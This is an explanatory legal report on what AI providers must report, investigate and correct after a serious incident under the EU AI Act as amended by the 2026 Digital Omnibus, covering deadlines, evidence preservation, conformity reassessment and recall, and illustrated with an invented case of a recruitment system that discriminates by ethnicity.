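# What providers must do after a serious AI incident: the EU AI Act, with California and New York

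## What counts as a serious AI incident, and which duties apply now?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets out what companies must do before they sell or use AI in Europe, and when it fails. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Lawmakers modelled much of it on product-safety law, where a manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale. After what the Act calls a "serious incident", such as an AI system contributing to a death or to large-scale discrimination, the company behind the system must report to a public authority, investigate and correct the cause. California and New York have enacted their own reporting laws for developers of the most capable models.

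Whether a company has these duties today depends on what it makes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have them, but a company that sells a recruitment filter will not have them before December 2027. The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Many commentaries still describe the earlier timetable.

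### The actors and the two tracks

Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Providers outside Europe have the same duties as European ones if they sell in Europe, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

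Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office receive the reports. Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check products on the market and can order their correction, withdrawal or recall. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems that the models' developers build on them.

One track of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and *Article 73* contains the duty to report incidents with them. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples of these uses.

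The other track covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is the trained core that developers build into many different products. If its capabilities or reach are great enough, the Act adds duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. One provision collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that capability alone should not be enough, and that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as the Act defines it. On that reading, a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not be covered. Article 55(1)(c) contains the incident duty for models with systemic risk, which does not apply to providers of ordinary general-purpose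 models.

A single product can fall on both tracks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. If the agent runs on a systemic-risk model and has a high-risk use, the model's developer has duties under Article 55 and the agent's maker has duties under the high-risk rules. The paper also cites draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses across its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the Commission keeps that reading, the high-risk track will be much wider than it appears from the list in Annex III.

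### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these harms in the most detail, and most of the examples below come from it. It covers only high-risk systems, and some of its lists still end in empty brackets.

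- (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health. A system classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Hospitalisation is enough to make a harm to health serious.
- (b) A "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". An AI controller disables a power substation that will take years to replace.
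- (c) An infringement of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
- (d) Serious harm to property or the environment. A control system at a chemical plant releases waste into a river.

The second harm covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. A regional blackout that engineers reverse overnight doesn't qualify, however much it cost, but it would still be a serious incident if somebody died or the outage did serious damage of another kind.

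The third harm poses the opposite difficulty. Point (c) does not include the word "serious", so read literally it covers any breach of a rule protecting fundamental rights, even a single unfair rejection. The European Commission's draft would require a report only where an infringement significantly interferes with Charter rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise be overwhelmed by notices that call for no action. That may well be sensible, but the wording of the Act gives no basis for a threshold of scale, so a provider that relies on that threshold risks a court reading point (c) as written.

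The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft defines a malfunction as any failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, a drop in accuracy and temporary downtime. Almost any fault can therefore qualify, provided it has actually led to one of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. Providers do not have to report a near miss, an event that could have caused a serious incident but did not, under this definition. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, uses a wider definition that includes any "near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a separate category, "AI hazard", for events that are only potentially harmful.

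### "Directly or indirectly"

The definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". Indirect harm matters because AI systems seldom injure anyone by themselves. Instead, a person or another machine acts on a wrong answer. The Commission's draft applies a but-for test, under which a fault is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the form it did without the fault. Its standard example is a system that misreads a medical image and so leads a physician to give the wrong treatment. The resulting injury counts even though the physician decided on the treatment.

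Certainty about the cause is not necessary either. Under Article 73(2) a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to trigger the report.

Under the draft, indirect causation should count only where the deployer used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident did not come from wrong and unexpected use. This limit is also absent from Article 3(49). The limit will matter most for general-purpose assistants, which people often use in unexpected ways.

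The Commission's draft gives an example of indirect causation in which a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable and the bank refuses the loan. This shows a causal link, but probably not a reportable harm, because one refused loan is hardly an infringement on a large scale.

### A definition for systems, applied to models

Article 55(1)(c), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" in terms of AI systems. A model is not a system until someone adds at least an interface, so a model provider has to read the definition as covering harm that a system causes through its model.

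The concept of malfunction works for a chatbot that talks a user into self-harm, but less well when a model causes harm by doing a task competently. As the Commission's draft explains it, malfunction presupposes an intended purpose and a promised level of performance. A recruitment filter has both, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. If such a model ably helps an intruder get into a hospital's network, it has arguably not malfunctioned, and the provider has only the undefined word "incident" to go on.

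It can also be hard to tell that the model caused the harm. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, observe that a model's capabilities form in training and are inherited by every system built on it, but are not visible from any single application. One flaw may cause dozens of small harms at different deployers, none of them serious alone. Gomez and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compared the EU and Californian regimes and identified the lack of any mechanism for adding such incidents together as a gap.

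The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code that model providers can use to show compliance. Its signatories must also report cybersecurity breaches, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Article 3(49) does not list those breaches, and this matters because the theft of a model's trained parameters may harm nobody on the day it happens. The Code's incident commitments also apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whereas lawyers can dispute whether the statutory duty covers testing before release. On 4 November 2025 the Commission issued a separate reporting template for model incidents, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes.

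Providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the AI Office does not start from the assumption that they comply. Recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Union's own explanation of its amendments, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that compliance with the Code provides one.

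### From notice to a revised risk assessment

The duties on both tracks follow roughly the same order. First, the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the harm. The provider then reports the incident, within two to fifteen days for a high-risk system, depending on the harm, and investigates it. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires a risk assessment of the incident, and the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

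The provider then takes corrective action, which is any step that removes the cause of a non-conformity or a risk. This can range from a software change to withdrawal, which stops further supply, or recall, which takes back or disables systems already with deployers. Finally, the provider revises its risk assessment to reflect what it has learned. For high-risk systems, this revision is part of the continuous risk management under Article 9, and for models it is part of the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

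In an emergency, a provider may need to depart from this order, containing the harm at once and reporting before it has all the facts. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report. The two tracks also differ in how detailed their duties are. Article 55 does not expressly require an investigation after an incident, but the Code calls for signatories to do a root-cause analysis, which examines why an incident happened, including the failures that allowed its immediate cause.

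### What applies now

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus changed neither date. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Omnibus changed the dates in Article 113 for high-risk systems. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which cover classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. Recital 40 attributes the change to delays with the technical standards and the national authorities. The new dates also apply to the duty to correct a faulty system (Article 20) and the deployer's duties (Article 26), because both are in Section 3.

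Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not defer, so under the Act's general rule it has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, which predates the Omnibus, also gives August 2026. However, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting.

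Latvijas Banka is right in practice, although its conclusion has to be inferred because it is not stated in the Omnibus. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the deferred Section 1, so no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

Article 73 does not yet bind providers of the high-risk systems on sale today. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III applies, the Regulation covers its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. The only exception is the prohibitions in Article 5, which apply regardless. A literal reader could object that anyone can already tell which products match the descriptions in Annex III, and that lawmakers who deferred three sections by name must have meant to leave Article 73 in force. But Article 111(2)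 limits the whole Regulation, including Article 73. Recital 42 is consistent with this reading, since it lists Article 73 among the rules that lawmakers want carried over into machinery law by 2 August 2028, to keep pace with the high-risk regime.

| Duty | Formal start | Practical start |
|---|---|---|
| Model incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
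| Correction and deployer duties, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems |
| Correction and deployer duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028, for new or significantly changed systems |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems, Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | As in the two rows above |

Article 111(2) will still exempt some systems after 2027. According to Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and later units of the same design share it. A hiring tool that first went on sale in 2026, and whose design stays the same, could discriminate against thousands of applicants in 2029 without its provider having to report it under Article 73. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Duties under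 other EU laws, such as those on network security and medical devices, do not depend on these dates.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product side of the track by removing machinery. The Commission must write equivalent rules, including incident reporting, into the machinery regulation by August 2028. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission may limit specific obligations in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where sectoral law protects people at least as well. This power covers Article 20 on corrective action but not Article 73 on incident reporting.

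### Reports that go to the AI Office

A provider ordinarily reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Under the new Article 75(1a), it reports to the AI Office instead for two kinds of system: high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. For example, a model developer that sells its own recruitment agent would report an incident with it to the AI Office, while an unrelated firm that built the same agent on a licensed model would report to the national authority.

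Even when a system and its model share a developer, national authorities remain responsible for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. Deployers come under the AI Office only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The paragraph concerns high-risk systems, so, like Article 73, it does not apply yet.

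Once it takes effect, a developer whose agent causes serious harm may have to send the AI Office two reports, one about the system and one about the underlying model. The AI Office will also be better placed than most national bodies to find out what happened, because Article 75a lets it order access to a system, require a company to retain data and inspect premises.

Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office must pass the relevant information from a report to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. That paragraph does not require anyone to inform the authority of the state where the harm occurred, if that is a different state. For example, if a developer's representative is in Ireland and its system injures someone in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1d) requires notice to Portugal only when the AI Office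 intends to restrict, withdraw or recall the system on the Portuguese market.

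## What must a high-risk system's provider report and investigate?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority and investigate it. The article sets strict deadlines for the first report, but it specifies little about what the investigation must cover and does not expressly require the provider to send the results to anyone.

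### The trigger and the time limits

Under Article 73(2), the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider therefore has to investigate a little before reporting. Suppose a lift with an AI safety component drops and breaks a passenger's leg. The provider has to find out whether the component was controlling the lift at the time and whether its output could explain the fall, but it can investigate why the component failed after it reports.

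If somebody has died, Article 73(4) requires the provider to report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship between the system and the death. Every kind of incident also has a final deadline for reporting, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | When to report at once | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death | When the provider establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days |
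| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately, with no causal finding mentioned | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | Immediately, with no causal finding mentioned | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | When the provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days |

A provider must report once it is confident of the cause, without waiting for the 15 days to run out. If it is confident on day three, a report on day fourteen is late. Under Article 73(2), the reporting period must also take account of how severe the incident is.

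Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement", broadly, as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same operator, occurring at the same time in at least three member states. However, the European Commission's draft guidance says the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident. The Act's wording supports this, because Article 73(3) only shortens the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", which is a report of a serious incident.

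The two-day limit could apply more often than it seems. Software that discriminates on a large enough scale to meet the Commission's draft test will often be on sale in several countries, so the usual limit for such incidents may be two days rather than fifteen.

### The draft guidance and its critics

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. On 30 May 2026, the Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), still included only the drafts. Even a final version would not bind a court, because its purpose under the Act is to "facilitate compliance".

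The draft's broad reading of indirect causation also covers recruitment systems. If a system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, it is a cause of the harm even though the employer makes the final decision, since the employer looks only at the remaining applications.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft for assuming one system, one occurrence and a simple causal chain. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by reacting to each other, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacting to each other drove share prices down. Neither would fall under Article 73, because fuel pricing and securities trading are not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The paper's third example, falsified data spreading through AI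 systems that control a power grid, is closer to the Act's scope.

The objection is partly right. The Commission's but-for test can handle two systems. If two grid controllers react to each other and wreck a substation, removing either one would have prevented the damage, so both providers have to report. The test works badly when so many systems take part that removing any one would have changed nothing, because each provider could then argue that its own system was not a cause.

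The other disputed term is "large scale". The Commission's examples of reportable infringements include a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The draft doesn't specify a number of victims or a period over which to count them. Respondents to the questionnaire that accompanied the draft, the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, could supply examples of infringements that should and should not qualify, which suggests that the Commission had not yet settled on a threshold. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition of a serious incident.

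Under the draft, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

### When a provider "becomes aware"

All three outer limits run from the day the provider "becomes aware" of the serious incident, but neither the Act nor the draft defines the phrase. It could mean the day of the first complaint or the day the provider concludes that its system probably caused the harm.

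The second reading has some support in the text. A serious incident is by definition one in which an AI system leads to harm, so a provider that sees no connection between its system and the harm is arguably not yet aware of a serious incident. But this reading makes the 15-day limit almost useless, because the limit would start on the day the provider finds a causal link reasonably likely, when it already has to report immediately. The limit applies "in any event", which makes more sense if it starts earlier, when the provider learns of the harm and of its system's apparent involvement.

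The European Commission's template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), however, suggests that the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that the incident is reportable. It has separate fields for the date of detection and the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". If the deadline runs from the second date, a provider gains time by investigating slowly.

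It is also unclear whose awareness of the incident starts the deadline running. Article 73(2) refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". This could mean that the provider's deadline starts running when the deployer learns of the incident. More probably, it covers a deployer that reports the incident itself because it cannot reach the provider. The draft is inconsistent, mentioning only the provider in its general passage on deadlines but the "provider/deployer" in its passage on infrastructure.

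Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, the safest course is to count the reporting deadline from the first credible information and to send an incomplete report if necessary. An early report commits the provider to very little. According to a statement at the end of the template, submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. The template also has a box for a final report on an incident that turned out not to be reportable, with space for the reasons.

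### The first report and the authority's seven days

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, the draft would have it report to the authority of the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

The Act does not list what a report must contain, so the template is especially important. It has fields for the type of harm, the system's registration number and software version, what went wrong, the likely causality, and any steps the provider has already taken. It also has a field for the estimated number of "users affected", which is a poor fit when the people harmed are not users, such as job applicants assessed by a recruitment system.

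Article 73(5) sets no deadline for completing an incomplete first report, although the template has a field for when the authority should expect the complete one. Under the draft, for example, a provider should send an initial report if it still can't tell after two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible.

The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take "appropriate measures" under Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. According to Latham & Watkins, these may include recalls, withdrawals and bans on supplying the product. If a provider reports on the last permitted day, the authority's deadline falls on day 9 after an infrastructure failure and on day 22 after most other incidents. The investigation may well be unfinished by then, so the authority will often have to decide from an incomplete report.

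Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, "whether or not they have taken action on it", so the Act allows for reports that lead to no action.

If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these bodies now request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

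### The investigation

Under Article 73(6), after reporting a serious incident, the provider must without delay carry out "the necessary investigations" into the incident and the system. These must include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action. The Act does not set a method or a deadline for completing the investigations, or require an independent investigator.

The AI Act also does not define the risk assessment of the incident. A useful assessment has to establish how severe the harm was, who else is exposed to the same fault, and how likely the fault is to recur while the system stays in use. The provider needs this information to decide how quickly to act. A fault that appears only with one deployer's unusual settings calls for a different response from one that affects every copy.

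The provider must cooperate with the authorities during the investigation and, where relevant, with the notified body, an independent organisation that certifies certain products before sale. Under the draft's interpretation, cooperation includes replying within 24 hours, a limit that does not appear in Article 73. The draft's explanation of when the notified body's involvement is relevant is unfinished. It breaks off after a colon, and the Commission invited respondents to its questionnaire to suggest the factors that should decide this.

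### Preserving the evidence while fixing the fault

Under Article 73(6), the provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes.

The Commission's draft lists changes that may count as alterations:

- software updates, hardware replacements or new configurations in the components involved in the incident
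- changes that remove data needed for a technical investigation, such as overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
- changes to log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms that make it harder to reconstruct what happened

Almost any effective repair is on this list. The ban is on investigations, but it probably covers repairs too, because under Article 73(6) the investigation includes corrective action. The ban therefore appears to conflict with the need to stop the harm. A discriminatory filter rejects more people each day it stays in use, and Article 73(6) contains no exception for emergencies.

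The conflict between repairing a system and preserving evidence is limited, because the provider only has to inform the authority before starting the repair and does not need permission or have to wait. It can announce the repair in its initial report and start work immediately after sending it. It can often preserve the evidence too. With most software, the provider can store the faulty version, its settings and its logs, then repair a copy. This is harder with physical products, since replacing a damaged sensor may destroy evidence of how it failed, but the provider can keep the old part.

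The timing is less clear. Article 73(6) refers to investigations "following the reporting", so on a literal reading it does not cover the period before the report, and a provider could patch the system on day one and report on day fourteen. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the words "prior to informing the competent authorities" suggest that the provider must notify them before it first alters the system. The most likely breach is an innocent one, in which an engineer receives a complaint in the afternoon and releases a fix that evening, before anyone in the company has considered whether the event is reportable.

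The rule also does little for systems that continue to learn in use. A provider that left such a system running would not break the ban, because the system changes without any investigation, but the provider would still lose the version that caused the harm. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but logs alone may not be enough to recreate an earlier state of the model.

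### Who sees the results

Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to report what its investigation found. Paragraph 5 mentions a "complete report", but only as a follow-up to an incomplete one, and that report concerns the incident rather than the investigation. Paragraph 6 requires the provider to investigate and cooperate, but not to submit its findings. A provider that files a full report on day ten and discovers a deeper cause in month three could argue that it does not have to report the new cause.

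The Commission's draft template would fill this gap. Its final report has a field for the provider's evaluation of "possible root causes" and its conclusion. It also has boxes for whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, why not if it hasn't, and whether the assessment is still adequate. But a form cannot create a duty that the Act does not contain. Without these fields, an authority can still obtain the findings by requesting documents, but it has to know that there is something to request.

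### Back into the risk file

The provider must also use the findings to change how it manages the system's risks. No single article lists the steps to take after an incident, so this duty comes from reading three articles together.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, describes software that records indicators of the system's behaviour and raises automatic alerts when they shift, for instance because the training data have aged. If such monitoring fails to detect an incident, the provider has reason to change the indicators. Where relevant, Article 72(2) also requires the provider to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems.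 This partly answers Fernández Ashman and colleagues, because the provider should be watching for the effects of these interactions even though the incident template has space for only one system.

Article 9 requires the provider to have a risk management system and to review and update it throughout the AI system's life. As part of this, the provider must evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data. After an incident, it adds the risk it had missed to the risk file, or raises its estimate of one it had thought unlikely, and then decides what measures will make the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the AI system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. If the system passed those tests and still caused the harm, the tests need changing too.

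Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date. Authorities use it to check compliance, and it describes the risk management system, the changes made to the AI system during its life and the monitoring plan. If the provider repairs the system without updating the documentation, authorities will be checking an outdated description.

The Omnibus made the monitoring plan more flexible. Instead of setting a binding template, the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment and the other Annex III uses.

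### When a repair needs a new conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements or changes its intended purpose.

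A repair after an incident usually won't change the system's intended purpose, so whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the provider planned the change and whether it affects compliance. Going back to an earlier version that has already passed an assessment should not count. Retraining the model on different data probably does, because it affects the technical requirements for accuracy and data quality. A change that improves the system can still count, because the definition covers changes that affect compliance, not only those that reduce it.

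A provider can prepare for this by describing in the original assessment the corrections it expects to make, such as adjusting a decision threshold within stated limits. Those corrections are then planned and do not count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) applies the same principle to systems that continue to learn after sale.

For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without a notified body. For some biometric systems and many Annex I products, a notified body has to take part, and the wait for its approval could keep a repaired system off the market. This possible delay gives the provider a reason to choose a smaller repair, or to describe a large one as small.

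The incentive is worse for older systems. A system that was already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus confirms that such a change brings in all the high-risk obligations, including the conformity assessment, and Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider therefore takes on all these obligations if it redesigns an old system to remove a bias, but stays exempt if it leaves the design alone, although discrimination law applies either way.

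### A recruitment system in May 2028

The following case is invented. In January 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply to recruitment, a Dutch company starts selling a system that ranks job applications. Employers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany buy it.

On Wednesday 3 May, a Dutch employer forwards the company a complaint from a rejected applicant of Moroccan descent, who has learned that a less qualified friend got an interview. A single discriminatory rejection might be reportable on a literal reading of Article 3(49)(c), but not under the Commission's draft. The company doesn't yet have evidence for or against discrimination. It enters the complaint in its monitoring records, stores a copy of the model and its logs, and starts comparing results across groups.

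The comparison requires data on ethnicity, which the company has to infer from names. EU data protection law restricts the processing of such data, but Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the Omnibus, exceptionally permits it where strictly necessary to detect bias.

On Tuesday 9 May, the company finds that, among applicants with similar qualifications, the system recommends 21% overall but only 9% of those with North African names. The pattern is the same in all three countries. A causal link is now more than reasonably likely, so the company must report immediately. Because the same practice is harming people in three member states, this is probably also a widespread infringement, which would make Thursday 11 May the latest date for reporting. Only the later starting date is workable in a case like this, because if "aware" meant the day of the complaint, the two days would have ended on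 5 May, before the company could have known that other countries were affected.

The company sends an initial report to the Dutch, Belgian and German authorities the same day, saying that it will switch off the ranking function at once and retrain the model later. It then switches the function off, and employers go back to reading applications themselves. The authorities have until 16 May to take appropriate measures. They must also inform the Commission and their national equality bodies.

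The investigation takes four weeks. The immediate cause is that the model learned from one large client's past hiring decisions to favour applicants from certain postcodes, which were a proxy for ethnicity. The company also investigates why nobody noticed. It finds that its tests before release compared men with women and older applicants with younger ones, but never compared ethnic groups, and that its monitoring tracked only overall accuracy.

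On 6 June the company sends a follow-up report with these findings, using the Commission's template. It then removes the postcodes and retrains the model on data from more employers. The company had not foreseen these changes in the original assessment, and they affect both accuracy and data quality, so it treats them as a substantial modification. It carries out a new conformity assessment itself, finishes on 30 June and puts the system back into service on 3 July.

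By then the risk file has a new entry for discrimination through data that stand in for ethnicity. The company had rated discrimination as unlikely and now records it as having occurred. Under the new measures, it tests the system across ethnic groups before each release, with a maximum permitted gap, and compares recommendation rates every month, with an alert if the gap returns. The technical documentation describes the retrained model and the revised monitoring plan. In the final report, the company ticks "yes" for whether it has reviewed the risk assessment and "no" for whether the old one was still adequate.

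Article 73 does not require the company to tell any of this to the applicants the system rejected between January and May, so they may never learn of it.

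## When must a high-risk system be corrected, withdrawn or recalled?

The recruitment company in that example switched its system off first and repaired it later. Article 73 of the AI Act requires corrective action after a serious incident but does not specify which kind. Article 20 lists the options, and it applies whether or not the system has harmed anyone. If the provider does too little, market surveillance authorities can order further action under Articles 79 and 82.

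### The two triggers

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 20*, sets separate duties for non-conformity and risk. Under paragraph 1, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Under paragraph 2, a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the risk, and inform the market surveillance authorities.

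Neither trigger requires a serious incident, so Article 20 covers some near misses that Article 73 does not. Suppose a system that controls a gas network opens the wrong valve, and an engineer closes it by hand before it causes any harm. The provider has no serious incident to report, but if the event reveals a risk, it must investigate and inform the authorities. Paragraph 1 also requires a provider to fill any gap it finds in its technical documentation, but the provider doesn't have to tell the authorities if the gap endangers nobody.

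The harder case is a system that conforms to the Act and still causes harm. Suppose a provider documents that its system for ranking emergency calls by urgency underrates one urgent call in 500, and judges this acceptable because human dispatchers do worse. A caller then dies after one of these errors. The provider may well have to report the death under Article 73, but one expected error doesn't show that the system fails to conform, or that its risk is greater than the provider thought.

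Now suppose the provider learns that the system underrates one in 50 urgent calls from speakers of a regional dialect, a flaw that its tests missed even though they met the Act's requirements. The second trigger should apply, because the condition at the start of paragraph 2 mentions only a risk. Article 82 also gives authorities powers over compliant systems that present a risk, and they could seldom use those powers if providers did not report such risks. One objection is that paragraph 2 requires the provider to inform authorities of "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that there is always some non-compliance, and the Commission's non-binding summary of the article suggests the same.

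Paragraph 2 does not itself require the provider to correct anything. In practice, the provider soon has to address the problem anyway, because the duty of continuous risk management in Article 9 covers newly discovered risks. If the provider knows about the dialect problem and does not address it, the system no longer conforms to Article 9, and the first trigger also applies.

| Situation | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (20(1)) | Investigate and inform authorities (20(2)) |
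|---|---|---|
| Gap in the documentation, no danger | Yes | No |
| Recruitment filter that discriminates by ethnicity | Yes | Yes |
| Harm from an error at the documented, acceptable rate | No | No |
| Conforming system with a newly discovered danger | Once the provider fails to reduce it | Yes |

### What counts as a risk

The Act uses "risk" in two senses. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so every system carries some risk. Article 20(2) uses the narrower sense in Article 79(1), which refers to a "product presenting a risk" under the Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019). Broadly, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and foreseeable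 use.

Neither regulation sets a numerical limit for "acceptable" risk. The natural starting point is the provider's own risk file, which records the level of risk the provider accepted before sale. An authority can disagree with that level, but a provider whose system exceeds it will find it hard to argue that the system presents no risk.

Article 79(1) also limits "risk" to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A release of chemical waste that kills fish but endangers no people can be a serious incident under Article 3(49)(d), yet the system that caused it does not present a "risk" under Article 79(1). Article 20(2) then does not apply, although Article 73 does.

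### What the four actions mean for software

The Act defines only two of the four actions, withdrawal and recall. General product law defines recall only as the return of the product. That makes little sense for software, because a deployer that returns a file may still have a copy. The AI Act also counts taking a system out of service or disabling it as a recall, so the categories of disabling and recall overlap.

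What a provider has to do depends on how it delivers the system:

| Action | Download | Online interface | Inside a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring into conformity | Release an update that each deployer installs | Change the version on the provider's servers | Update remotely or send a technician |
| Withdraw | Remove the file from shops and download sites | Accept no new customers | Stop shipping unsold units |
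| Disable | Revoke the licence key, if the software checks one | Switch off the function or the whole service | Switch off the AI function, if the product is safe without it |
| Recall | Have deployers uninstall the software and delete copies | End existing customers' access | Take units out of service or have them returned |

Withdrawal alone does not protect people already exposed to the system. A provider that stops selling a faulty credit-scoring service to new banks has withdrawn it, but banks that already use the service continue to refuse loans based on its scores.

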